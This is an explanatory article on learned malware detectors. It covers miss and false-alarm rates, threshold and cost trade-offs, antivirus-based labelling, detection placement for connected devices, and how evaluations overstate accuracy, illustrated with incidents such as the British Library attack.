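# Malware that learned detectors call benign: what a miss costs, and how deliberate evasion raises the stakes

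## What does a learned malware detector decide, and what counts as a miss?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines malware as software or firmware intended to carry out an unauthorised process that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. NIST's examples include viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware. A malware detector is a program that classifies other programs as malicious or benign (harmless), then blocks the malicious ones and lets the benign ones run. A learned detector classifies them using a statistical model trained on a large collection of programs already labelled malicious or benign. A miss occurs when a detector classifies a malicious program as benign.

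The older method, still in wide use, is the signature, a pattern of bytes or a fingerprint of a whole file that identifies known malware. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, describe how a vendor makes one. An analyst checks whether anyone has already reported the suspicious file and, if not, takes it apart. The analyst then writes a pattern that describes it, tests that the pattern does not match innocent programs, and sends it to customers' machines. Matching is fast and raises few false alarms. But a malware writer can rearrange an old program's code so that it does the same thing and no longer matches, and a new program has no signature yet. Vhito and colleagues cite a count by the AV-TEST Institute, a testing laboratory, of more than 30 million new malicious or unwanted programs in the first half of 2026.

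Learned models exist to handle the files that signatures can't classify. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a complete Windows detector modelled on what vendors disclose about their own. They collected public signatures and kept the 236 that raised no false alarms on their training files. Those signatures were enough to classify about 13% of the test files correctly. A vendor's private database is presumably much better than this public set.

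### One file's path through a detector

A model takes numbers as input, so the first step is to convert the file into a list of numbers, called features. Static analysis computes them without running the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which includes a public dataset of 3.2 million files, describes each Windows program with 2,568 features. They cover the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, whether any of 76 strings or text patterns appear, what the file's headers contain, and details of any digital signature. Another 88 features record errors and warnings from parsing the file's structure, because malware that its author has compressed or modified often triggers them.

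None of these numbers is conclusive alone, so the model combines them into a score for how likely the file is to be malware. Joyce and colleagues used gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard choice. Training builds hundreds of small trees of yes-or-no questions about the features, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. The model computes the score from the sum of their outputs.

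Dynamic analysis takes its features from a program's behaviour. The detector runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which system functions the program calls, which files it changes and what it sends over the network. This can expose malicious code that a program unpacks or downloads only once it is running. But a sandbox run lasts a limited time and follows only some of the paths through a program, and some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing suspicious there.

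The last step compares the score with a threshold, and the choice of threshold can determine whether malware is blocked. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes an example. At 11:17 on October 24, 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded new ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment, disguised as a Flash update. The antivirus program on the computer flagged the file as suspicious and sent it to Microsoft's cloud service, where a neural network correctly classified it as malware with a probability of 81.6%. The service's default setting required 90% to block a file, so the ransomware ran.

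Meanwhile the service ran the file in a sandbox. A second model, using both static and dynamic features, put the probability of malware at 90.7%, and the service blocked the file when another customer downloaded it at 11:31. Nine customers had become victims in those 14 minutes. This was a miss even though the first model had judged the file more likely malicious than not, because a miss depends on whether the whole system lets the program run. Microsoft noted that customers willing to accept more false alarms could choose a lower blocking threshold, which could have stopped the first infection.

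Running every file in a sandbox would be slow. In the system of Ponte and colleagues, signature matching took hundredths of a second per file and extracting static features took about 0.26 seconds, while emulating a program's behaviour took about 8.1 seconds. Detectors therefore work in stages, running the fastest checks first. According to Microsoft's current documentation, Defender Antivirus starts with light models on the computer that classify a file within milliseconds. Cloud models can then examine a description of a suspicious file, then its full contents, then its behaviour in a sandbox.

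A staged detector needs a rule for which files go on from the static model to the slower behavioural model. With a single threshold on the static model, Ponte and colleagues could stop malware early, but every file that looked harmless still had to go through the behavioural model, and the average time per file was at least four seconds. Using two thresholds cut this time by roughly a factor of ten. The static model labels files that score below the lower threshold benign and those above the upper one malware, and only the files in between go on to the behavioural model. However, a malicious file that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the behavioural model, which might have caught it.

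### Four outcomes, two rates and a curve

Any verdict on any file falls into one of four boxes.

| | Detector blocks the file | Detector passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| File is malicious | Detection (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| File is harmless | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

The miss rate is the share of malicious files that the detector passes. If it scans 1,000 malicious files and passes 40, the miss rate is 4% and the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, is 96%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that the detector blocks. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate have different denominators, and neither can be calculated from the other.

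Lowering a detector's threshold makes it block more software, both malicious and benign, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising it has the opposite effect. In *Don't Trust Us* (2026), an Android detector with its original threshold missed roughly one malware sample in three. After its developers tuned the model and lowered the threshold, it missed about one in six. Precision, the share of alarms that concern real malware, fell by 0.085 to 0.846. A large part of the reduction in misses came from the threshold change alone.

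Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The whole curve describes a detector's quality, but a product has to operate at one point on it. A miss rate is therefore of little use to a buyer without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since a detector that blocks every file has no misses. Researchers often report detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, one of the fast two-threshold systems of Ponte and colleagues detected about 96% of malware, and the baseline model of Joyce and colleagues about 94%, though on different files. Real deployments are stricter. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need false-alarm rates below 0.1%, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists the need to keep both misses and false alarms very low as one of the particular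 difficulties of security work.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the figure most people reach for first, and it is a poor guide here. Write *p* for the share of files that are malicious. Then

accuracy = 1 − [*p* × miss rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate].

Misses lower accuracy only in proportion to *p*, the share of files that are malicious, and on an ordinary computer nearly all programs are harmless. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a detector with a 4% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate is 98.997% accurate. A detector that passes every file is 99.9% accurate, but it misses all the malware. This problem is often hard to see in test collections, because their builders usually include similar numbers of malicious and harmless files. In the main *EMBER2024* collection, the split is exactly even. Accuracy on such a collection does not carry over to a computer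 where malware is rare.

The area under the ROC curve, another popular summary, can also make a detector look better than it is. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it averages over all thresholds, including ones that cause too many false alarms for any product to use.

Attackers can also cause misses on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it, and NIST notes that the change is often minimal. Adversarial malware must score below the detector's threshold and still do its harm. Using it against a trained detector is called an evasion attack.

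### Where the labels come from

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which files are malicious. Nobody takes apart millions of files one by one to find out, so researchers combine the verdicts of existing antivirus products. Most use VirusTotal, an online service that scans an uploaded file with about 70 of these products and lists each verdict.

For *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues gathered files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They retrieved antivirus verdicts within a day of each file's arrival and again at least 90 days later. They labeled a file malicious if five or more antivirus products with no known relationship to one another flagged it, because vendors that share data or license one another's engines do not reach their verdicts independently. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after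 it first appeared, and they discarded files that fit neither label.

The wait gives vendors time to detect files they missed at first. The same dataset contains 6,315 files that no product flagged initially but that later received enough detections to count as malicious. If the researchers had labelled files on the first day, they would have marked all of these as harmless.

VirusTotal gives no overall verdict, so the cut-off of five is a judgement, and other researchers use different ones. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset paper on Android apps, reports that requiring more products to agree makes the "malicious" label more trustworthy but excludes a good deal of real malware. A good cut-off may also stop working well over time. In *Maat* (2020), the accuracy of several fixed cut-offs shifted between July and November 2019 as products changed their verdicts on the same apps.

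A more serious difficulty is malware that no product ever flags. Nextron Systems' *Plague* (August 2025) describes a Linux backdoor that let intruders bypass the login system. Several variants had been on VirusTotal over the previous year, and no product flagged any of them. Under a zero-detections rule, every variant would count as benign. A learned detector that passed the backdoor would be scored as correct, and a better detector that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm. A model trained on the file would learn from it as an example of harmless software.

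It is hard to say how common such files are, because they go undetected. *MASCOT* (2025) started from malware source code, which gave it evidence of the code's purpose that did not depend on antivirus products. It compiled the code and uploaded 1,161 of the resulting programs to VirusTotal. Of the specimens whose own documentation described them as malicious, 9.9% had no detections. Freshly compiled programs are not a sample of what circulates, so this figure does not estimate the share of hidden malware in a dataset like *EMBER2024*, but it does show that the share need not be tiny. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac software, also found files with zero detections that later turned out to have links to malicious behaviour. It therefore stopped treating "undetected" as proof that a file was benign, and marked a file as benign with high confidence only where its origin and other signs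 of trust supported that.

A published miss rate covers only malware that antivirus products eventually recognised. Learned detectors probably tend to overlook the same files as those products, since many of the products use learned models themselves. If so, the true miss rate is higher than the published one.

### Where detection runs for connected devices

A connected device is a networked product other than a general-purpose computer, such as a router, camera, TV box, sensor or medical device. NIST's *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) defines an Internet of Things (IoT) device more narrowly. This official definition requires at least one sensor or actuator as well as a network interface, which would exclude a plain router.

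Detection for these products can run on the device, at a gateway that connects several devices to the network, or in the cloud. Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026), in *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection*, match models to these places by their demands on computation, memory and response time. They put simple statistical models on the device, ensembles of decision trees at the gateway and deep neural networks in the cloud. This ordering makes sense, but the scores behind it are weaker. The researchers assigned them by judgement, and their example neural network rates as "low feasibility" even in the cloud, where they recommend running it. Their typical device also has 4 to 32 gigabytes of memory, which fits a small computer with an AI chip far better than a cheap camera.

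Where the detector runs also affects the data available to it. On the device, it can examine program files, but processors vary widely, and Qian, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* that attackers compile the same malware for several types of processor. Training data is also scarcer. Many connected devices run Linux, but 500 of the 50,500 files that *EMBER2024* includes for each week are in the format that Linux programs use.

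A detector on a gateway mostly has network traffic to analyze, so it decides whether a device is behaving as it should, rather than whether a file is malicious. A miss there is an infected device whose traffic the detector classifies as normal. A cloud detector can run the largest models, but someone must first send it the file or traffic data over a working connection.

Some detectors look in more than one place. *MADEA* (2025), a system for smart homes and offices, uses three features to check each network packet against a profile of the device that sent it. It also checks the device's memory. Traffic monitoring raises an alarm immediately, and the memory check can confirm that malware is present. Memory checks alone would miss malware that arrives and erases itself between checks.

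## Is a miss worse than a false alarm?

For a single file, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If a detector blocks a harmless program, somebody who wanted to run it notices and can normally get it restored. Malware that gets through often goes unnoticed, which gives the intruder time to steal data, encrypt it or spread to other machines. But harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, so a detector that almost never misses may raise so many false alarms that together they do more harm than the malware would have.

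### What a miss can cost

The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) describes an intrusion that crippled its research services for months. The Library's advisers later dated the first trace of an outsider on the network to 23:29 on October 25, 2023. Monitoring software blocked some suspicious activity at 00:21, and an alert reached the IT security manager at 01:15. The manager extended the block, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, and watched the logs. Colleagues examined the logs more closely later that day, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account. Then 440 gigabytes of data left the network at 01:30 on October 28. Staff discovered the attack six hours later, when one of them could not log in.

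The attackers copied about 600 gigabytes, or nearly half a million documents, and released them when the Library did not pay. They also encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. The Library brought back a searchable catalogue in mid-January 2024, but in March it was still rebuilding the systems it needed to restore its data.

One security product recognised and stopped the encryption attack on laptops and desktops, but older defensive software on the servers did not. The Library did not name either product or explain how the older one failed, so we cannot attribute the failure to a learned model. A miss does more damage when there is little else to stop an intruder, and the Library had other weaknesses. The server where the intruders probably entered did not require multi-factor authentication, and much of the Library's software was too old to reinstall after the attack.

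The unblocked account was a different kind of failure, because the monitoring software had raised a correct alarm but the people who investigated it could not tell it was correct. The Library does not attribute this to earlier false alarms. Still, an alarm prevents damage only if the people who receive it act on it, and they are less likely to act if most of the alarms they see are false.

### The cost-minimising rule

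Suppose a file has probability *q* of being malware. Write C_M for the cost of a miss and C_FA for the cost of a false alarm, and assume for now that correct verdicts cost nothing. Passing the file then costs *q* × C_M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *q*) × C_FA. Blocking is cheaper when

*q* × C_M > (1 − *q*) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

*q* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the detector should block any file that is more than 50% likely to be malware. If a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 10, that cut-off falls to 10/1,010, or about 1%, so the detector should block even a file that is 98% likely to be harmless. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the unit can be money, hours of work or anything else.

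This doesn't mean that a vendor should set its model's threshold to 0.01, because the model's score may not be a real-world probability. Take a well-calibrated model trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the split in the main *EMBER2024* collection. It gives a score of 0.5 to a file whose features are equally common in both groups. On a network where one file in a thousand is malicious, the same file has a 0.1% chance of being malware. To reach a 1% chance, its features must be about ten times as common among malicious files as among harmless ones, which would give it a score of about 0.91. A vendor that wanted to block files with at least a 1% chance of being malware on that network would therefore set the threshold at about 0.91. For the same reason, the 90% that Microsoft's cloud service required in 2017 before blocking a file doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft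 considered false alarms worse than misses.

The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. In *Reducing False Negatives in Ransomware Detection*, Bold, Al-Khateeb and Ersotelos (2022) write that the cost of a ransomware infection is unpredictable but typically large, while the cost of filtering out false alarms is more predictable. In *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues suggest that missing ransomware may cost several orders of magnitude more than having an analyst check a false alarm. For detectors of port scans, which probe a machine for open network connections, they think the two errors may cost about the same, or the false alarm may cost more. The comparison also depends on whose costs the rule includes, since an infected camera or router can do most of its harm to people other than its owner.

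### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that performs roughly like the *EMBER2024* baseline catches 94.48% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malware, it catches about 945 and misses about 55. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless files, which is 9,990. Only about 945 of its 10,935 alarms are real, or fewer than one in eleven.

People tend to expect far better from a detector that catches 94% of malware. Marwah and colleagues call this the base-rate fallacy, in which people see a high detection rate and underestimate the number of false alarms because they ignore how rare real threats are. For half the alarms in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% without lowering the detection rate.

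Whether such a detector is worth running depends on the cost ratio. The table counts every cost in units of one false alarm.

| Cost of one miss | Total cost of 55 misses | Total cost of 9,990 false alarms | Both together | Cost with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 550 | 9,990 | 10,540 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5,500 | 9,990 | 15,490 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 55,000 | 9,990 | 64,990 | 1,000,000 |

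If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the organisation would do slightly better with no detector. If it costs a hundred times as much, the false alarms still cost almost twice as much in total as the misses, but the detector avoids about 85% of the loss. So the detector isn't necessarily bad just because more than ten in eleven of its alarms are false. If a miss costs a thousand times as much, misses account for most of the total cost, and lowering the threshold would probably reduce it.

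The table treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which understates the harm from a detector that raises many of them. Marwah and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which operators who see frequent false alarms start to ignore all alarms. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of harmless files may also dismiss a malicious one that the detector correctly flagged, and the organisation then suffers the same harm as from a miss.

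False alarms add up quickly on a company network. Elastic's *Machine Learning*, a security vendor's introduction to the subject, assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the example above. A Windows 7 computer holds about 50,000 executable files, so the detector would flag 50 harmless ones on each computer. Across 40,000 computers, that makes two million false alarms.

This estimate assumes that every file is scanned and nobody corrects the errors, so it probably overstates the work involved. Most computers in a company hold copies of the same programs, so an administrator who marks one file as safe can clear thousands of alarms at once. But for the same reason, a single wrong verdict on a common file can disable thousands of computers.

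### When security software does the damage

In 2010, an antivirus update classified a core Windows file as malware and quarantined it. Computers that accepted the update restarted repeatedly. According to the National Academies, the fault affected 2,500 of the 6,000 computers at Upstate University Hospital in New York. In Rhode Island, a third of hospitals had to postpone elective surgery and stop treating emergency patients without traumas. A faulty update caused this, not a learned model's score, but a cloud model that misjudged a common file could do similar damage. Administrators can restore a quarantined file, but hospitals may already have postponed operations by then.

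Industrial plants face the same problem, because a protected computer may be controlling machinery. Siemens found that Microsoft Defender Antivirus had no "alert only" setting for its Simatic process control systems. If a plant set Defender to ignore threats, nobody was alerted when Defender found malware. Any other setting could make the suspected file inaccessible, even if the file was harmless. Kovacs, in *Siemens Notifies Customers of Microsoft Defender Antivirus Issue*, quotes Siemens's warning that this could cause "loss of monitoring and control of the plant". Siemens advised operators to assess which risk they preferred, and said they could use different settings for different groups of machines.

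iTnews' *AusCERT2012* (2012) reports one such disruption, described in a talk by Mark Fabro, president of the security firm Lofty Perch. An antivirus scan at a large US natural-resources company had removed operating-system files and crippled its control system. Fabro also described a gas utility where malware had created files with the same names as critical control files. He said antivirus software would have removed both the malware's files and the real ones, halting energy production. The article names neither company, so the accounts are hard to check.

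People have also reported smaller incidents first-hand. Dorušák (2024) wrote on Schneider Electric's user forum that antivirus software had deleted two files belonging to the company's GeoSCADA control program. An administrator's account on the SANS Internet Storm Center describes a system that inspects network traffic and blocks suspected attacks. After an update, it treated every reply from the site's industrial devices as a sign of compromise and cut off two control networks. A false alarm is visible, but it isn't always obviously false. The administrator needed an hour or two to establish that these alarms were false, partly because the devices did seem infected at first.

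A false alarm can also discourage people from installing a security fix. Several antivirus engines flagged patch files for Desigo CC, a Siemens system that manages heating, fire safety and power in buildings. Siemens checked the files against its own source code and found no tampering. Kovacs reported in *Siemens Says Desigo CC Files Flagged as Malware by Security Engines* that the script Siemens suspects of triggering the alarms had not changed for months before engines began to flag it.

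The best-known medical case involved no false alarm. In February 2016, a monitoring computer went blank during a heart procedure, and the patient lay sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted it. IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* quotes the report to the US Food and Drug Administration. The antivirus program was scanning the machine every hour. Healthcare Dive reports that the investigation blamed the customer's installation, because the manufacturer had advised scanning only vulnerable files and skipping medical images. The procedure ended successfully. Running a detector on such a device carries this kind of risk however accurate its verdicts are.

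Even a correct detection can lead to disruption. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026), the industrial security company Dragos reports that using office clean-up procedures to remove old, common malware from plant control systems has caused operational incidents. It offers plants three strategies: clean up immediately, plan the clean-up as a project, or document a decision to put it off. Putting it off leaves known malware in place, which Dragos warns becomes riskier as systems age.

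The simple cost rule leaves this out, because it assumes that a correct detection costs nothing. If removing real malware costs C_R, the cut-off for automatic removal becomes

*q* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M − C_R).

As the harm from removing a file approaches the harm from the infection, the cut-off approaches 100%, and automatic removal stops being worthwhile even when the detector reports 100% confidence. Raising an alert without touching the file avoids most of the harm from removal, so it makes sense to use a low cut-off for alerts and a much higher one for deletion, provided someone is available to read the alerts.

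### Which error makes customers leave

Vendors also risk losing customers when their products make errors. In *VB2017 preview*, Grooten (2017) describes how Holly Stewart and Joe Blackbird of Microsoft used data from customers' computers to study which errors led people to switch antivirus products. Stewart (2017) gave the results for home users of Windows Defender on Windows 10 between January and April 2017 in *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place*.

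Customers switched more often after a false alarm (3.4%) than after a miss (2.3%). Of those who had experienced neither error, 2.1% switched. The rate was highest after a false alarm on a widely used file, at 4.0%. After a false alarm on a very rare file, it was 2.2%, barely above the rate for customers who had experienced neither error.

The effect varied by country. In the United States, 2.8% of customers who experienced no error switched, compared with 10.1% of those who had a false alarm. In Poland, 3.4% switched without an error, 7.3% after a miss, and 11.1% after a false alarm. In Colombia, 0.2% switched without an error and 3.1% after either type of error.

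These figures are weak evidence of which error does more harm, because customers who never learn that malware got through have no reason to leave. Stewart and Blackbird counted a miss when Defender found a threat that was already active, or when a file that it had reported to Microsoft without blocking later proved malicious. In the second case, the customer may have seen nothing. Switching rates also don't track harm across types of malware. Ransomware does more harm than software bundlers, which install other programs alongside the one a user wanted. Yet 2.3% of customers switched after missed ransomware, which is hard to overlook once it has locked a person's files, and 2.7% switched after missed bundlers.

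The comparison is also observational, and people who install a lot of unusual software may both experience more errors and change antivirus products more readily. And 91.4% of the switching was not correlated with an error of either kind. Still, the study suggests that a vendor's commercial interest differs from its customers' interest in security. A vendor that set its threshold by looking only at lost customers would accept more misses than those customers would want if they knew about them.

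### Capping false alarms

Since a miss is so hard to price, the usual compromise is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and then miss as little malware as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion. If α* is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the task is to maximise the detection rate subject to

false-alarm rate ≤ α*.

With a single model, this usually means lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap. Researchers follow the same idea when they report detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

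A detector with several models has to divide one false-alarm limit among them. Yan, in *Be Sensitive to Your Errors*, found a way to do this when sorting known malware into 12 families, where a false alarm is a program assigned to the wrong family rather than a harmless program called malware. Yan trained separate classifiers on different features, including byte patterns, file headers and records of programs running. A program was assigned to a family if any classifier matched it to that family. This helps when some features are missing, but it also lets the classifiers' false alarms add up. Yan therefore searched for the way of dividing the limit that gave the highest overall detection rate. A staged malware detector also has to account for false alarms across all its stages, because five stages with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could together reach 0.5%.

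Yan checked the cap by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. A cap set this way holds on average for data like the training data. It may not hold after ordinary software changes, and the accompanying detection rate may fall once attackers adapt.

A cap on false alarms also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the example of a million files, raising the cap from 0.1% to 1% allows another 8,991 false alarms. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the change is worthwhile only if the detector catches at least 90 more of the 1,000 malicious files. The right cap depends on how common malware is, too. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, the same detector at a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 106 false alarms for every malicious file it caught.

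Keeping false alarms low can mean missing most malware. A sample results table in Stewart's slides includes a model that flags 0.4% of harmless items and misses 81% of malicious ones, with an overall accuracy of 97.2%. That model could be useful as one layer among several, but it would be a poor detector by itself. Elastic mentions the option of labeling files that fall between two thresholds "unknown", though a person or another system still has to decide what to do with them.

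### Putting the costs into the score

Another approach is to include the costs in the measure that developers use to compare models and choose thresholds. The common choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, which treats misses and false alarms alike. Marwah and colleagues propose a replacement called Cscore. If *P* is precision, *D* is the detection rate and *r* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, then

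Cscore = (1/*P* − 1) × *D* + *r* × (1 − *D*).

The first term is the number of false alarms per malicious file. The second is the share of malicious files missed, multiplied by *r*, the number of false alarms that one miss counts as. Lower is better, and a perfect detector scores zero. For the detector in the earlier example, with *r* at 100, the terms are about 10 and 5.5. The total of 15.5 is the table's figure of 15,490 divided by the 1,000 malicious files.

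Marwah and colleagues tested Cscore on five datasets: two of network intrusions and one each of credit card fraud, phishing addresses and possible flaws in source code. None contained malware files. On one of the intrusion datasets, choosing the threshold by F1 gave 0.65. Choosing it by Cscore, with a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, gave 0.42. With the lower threshold, detection rose from 96.1% to 99.3%, precision fell from 94.9% to 88.5%, and the weighted total of errors fell by 53%.

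Across the five datasets, choosing the threshold by Cscore cut costs by an average of 49% when the two errors had unequal costs. Most of that saving came from cases where false alarms were the costlier error. Averaging the published results separately gives a saving of about 65% in those cases and 33% where misses cost ten times as much. The test also favoured Cscore, because it measured success by the same cost that Cscore minimises, apparently on the same data used to choose the thresholds. Cscore was therefore very unlikely to do worse than the alternatives. The experiment shows how much a developer can lose by ignoring known costs, but it does not help estimate what a missed piece of malware costs.

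Misses are especially damaging when the malware is ransomware, but Bold and colleagues reviewed studies of learned ransomware detectors and found that they tended to report precision and overlook misses. A detector that flags only one file, and does so correctly, has a precision of 100% no matter how much ransomware it misses.

They also tested several models themselves on 730 malicious and 735 harmless programs. A neural network had the highest precision, 98.65%, and they judged it the most suitable overall. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had lower precision, at 92.73%, but missed none of the malicious programs.

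The better choice again depends on the cost ratio. If the test data had the same nearly even split as the full collection, the published figures imply that the neural network missed about 5% of the malware and flagged 1.3% of the harmless programs, while the random forest missed no malware but flagged almost 8% of the harmless programs. At those rates, in a million files of which 1,000 are malicious, the neural network would miss about 47 and raise 13,000 false alarms. The random forest would miss none and raise 78,000. A miss would have to cost roughly 1,400 times as much as a false alarm before the random forest became the better choice, which is quite plausible for ransomware on an organisation's servers. But the collection is too small to establish that the random forest never misses. Even if all 730 malicious programs had been in the test, zero misses would be compatible with a true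 miss rate of up to about 0.4%.

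## How often do detectors miss malware when nobody is trying to fool them?

Published miss rates for malware detectors range from about 0.2% to 74%, even when nobody has altered the malware to fool the detector being tested. Much of that variation comes from the choice of test files. Detectors catch nearly all common malware that has circulated for a month. They do much worse on malware from a new family (a group of related programs that share code) and on malware that other products have already missed. Results also depend on whether the testers score a single model that analyzes a file or a whole product that can also monitor the file as it runs.

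### New families and files that every product missed

For *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues gathered 3,238,315 files over 64 weeks in six formats: 32-bit, 64-bit and .NET programs for Windows, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. They trained a single baseline model on 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 from the last 12. The model detected 94.48% of the malicious test files at a 1% false-alarm rate. Half of the test files were malicious, so it missed about 16,700 malicious files and raised about 3,000 false alarms.

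Joyce and colleagues conclude that the model copes well with a few weeks of change. But they give one figure for all 12 weeks, which would hide any decline from the first week to the last. Most of the test malware also came from families in the training data. Twelve families account for 34% of the malware in the training and test sets, and the researchers removed near-identical files only within each week, so a close variant of a training file could appear in the test set. This overlap is realistic, since old families keep circulating, but it means the 94% mostly measures how well the model recognises relatives of the malware it was trained on.

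The researchers also tested the model on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training set, and on the challenge set, the 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first. They mixed each set with the 303,000 harmless test files. They published no detection rates for these tests, but gave the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the model's precision over all detection rates. It was 0.997 on the ordinary test set, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the challenge set.

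Part of this drop occurs because precision falls when malware is rare. Malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge set and 0.9% of the new-family set. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on that share, and it also fell, from at least 0.995 on the ordinary set to 0.954 on the challenge set. This means that, given one harmless and one malicious file, the model ranked the harmless file as more suspicious in at most one pair in 200 on the ordinary set and about one in 22 on the challenge set, so the challenge files were harder to classify. They were also harder than the new families, which had a higher precision-recall area despite a lower share of malware.

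Joyce and colleagues also trained a separate model for each format and tested it on the challenge files in that format.

| Format | Malware as a share of the test | Precision-recall area | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 1.8% | 0.665 | 0.969 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 1.3% | 0.465 | 0.950 |
| Windows, .NET | 2.6% | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| Android | 1.1% | 0.237 | 0.910 |
| Linux | 11.4% | 0.601 | 0.931 |
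| PDF | 11.8% | 0.784 | 0.907 |

The paper describes Android apps and 64-bit Windows programs as particularly hard to detect, but those two formats also had the smallest shares of malware. PDF documents rank second on the first measure and last on the second. The .NET programs were the easiest on both. The Linux result matters most for connected devices but rests on only 386 malicious files.

Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, counted 4,868 Windows programs in the challenge set, of which only 605 first appeared after the training period. Most of the others date from the same weeks as the training files, so the passage of time can't be the main reason the model struggled with the set. A detector in use when those files first appeared would probably have done worse, because it could not have learned from related malware that appeared later.

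### Why a random split flatters a model

Software and malware change over time, and this drift makes a trained model less accurate. Researchers hide this effect when they choose their test files at random from the whole collection. Suppose a malware author releases 1,000 variants of a program in June. A researcher who randomly sets aside a fifth of the year's files for testing will train the model on about 800 of the variants and test it on the other 200. A detector running on a customer's computer at the start of June would not have been trained on any of them.

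In 2019 Pendlebury and colleagues published TESSERACT, an evaluation framework with three rules for avoiding biased test results. First, every training file must be older than every test file. Second, the harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period, because otherwise a model can separate them by signs of age. Third, the share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use. *EMBER2024* follows the first two rules but breaks the third because half its files are malware.

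*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites TESSERACT's finding that such biases had inflated the results of Android malware detectors. It also cites an Android model, trained on one year of data, whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so we can't tell from the drop how much more malware the model missed.

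Sorting files by age is difficult. Most researchers date a file by its first upload to VirusTotal, but Raff and Kapoor, of the security company CrowdStrike, know of files that existed for months or years without reaching any such service. The creation date stored inside a Windows program is also unreliable. Malware authors forge it, and ordinary build tools can set it wrongly, so Raff and Kapoor found bad dates about as often in harmless programs as in malicious ones. They also trained models to estimate when a file first appeared, but none could put files into a useful chronological order. Even a time-ordered test may therefore treat some old malware as new.

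Changes in harmless software can cause misses too. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used 184,103 Windows files and MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. On software built with familiar tools, MalConv detected 99.92% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Canale then excluded all the harmless programs built with one Microsoft toolset from the training data and tested the model on them. It gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. With the threshold set high enough to keep false alarms at or below 1%, the model caught no malware.

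MalConv's ROC area in that test was still 0.958, slightly higher than the *EMBER2024* model's on the challenge set, even though MalConv caught nothing at a usable threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the problem was instead extra work, because MalConv sent 29.9% of the harmless programs from the unfamiliar toolset to a sandbox, compared with 0.09% of those built with familiar tools. The choice of features made a large difference, since a decision-tree model that used features of the file's structure still detected 99.2% of the malware.

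*Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for IoT Malware Detection* (Lyon, Saeedizade and Sengupta, 2026) tested four models for connected devices on IoT-23, a collection of 23 network recordings from 2018 and 2019, 20 of them from infected devices. The models classified flows, which are summaries of single connections, rather than files. In cross-validation on 25 million flows, a random forest missed 0.14% of the malicious ones. Logistic regression, the simplest and weakest of the four, missed 1.5%.

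Those rates are probably too optimistic. An infected device often makes nearly the same connection repeatedly, so similar flows from one recording can end up in both the training and the test data. Training on 30% of the data instead of 80% barely changed the results, as one would expect if many flows were nearly identical. A detector that misses one flow may also still catch the infection from a later connection.

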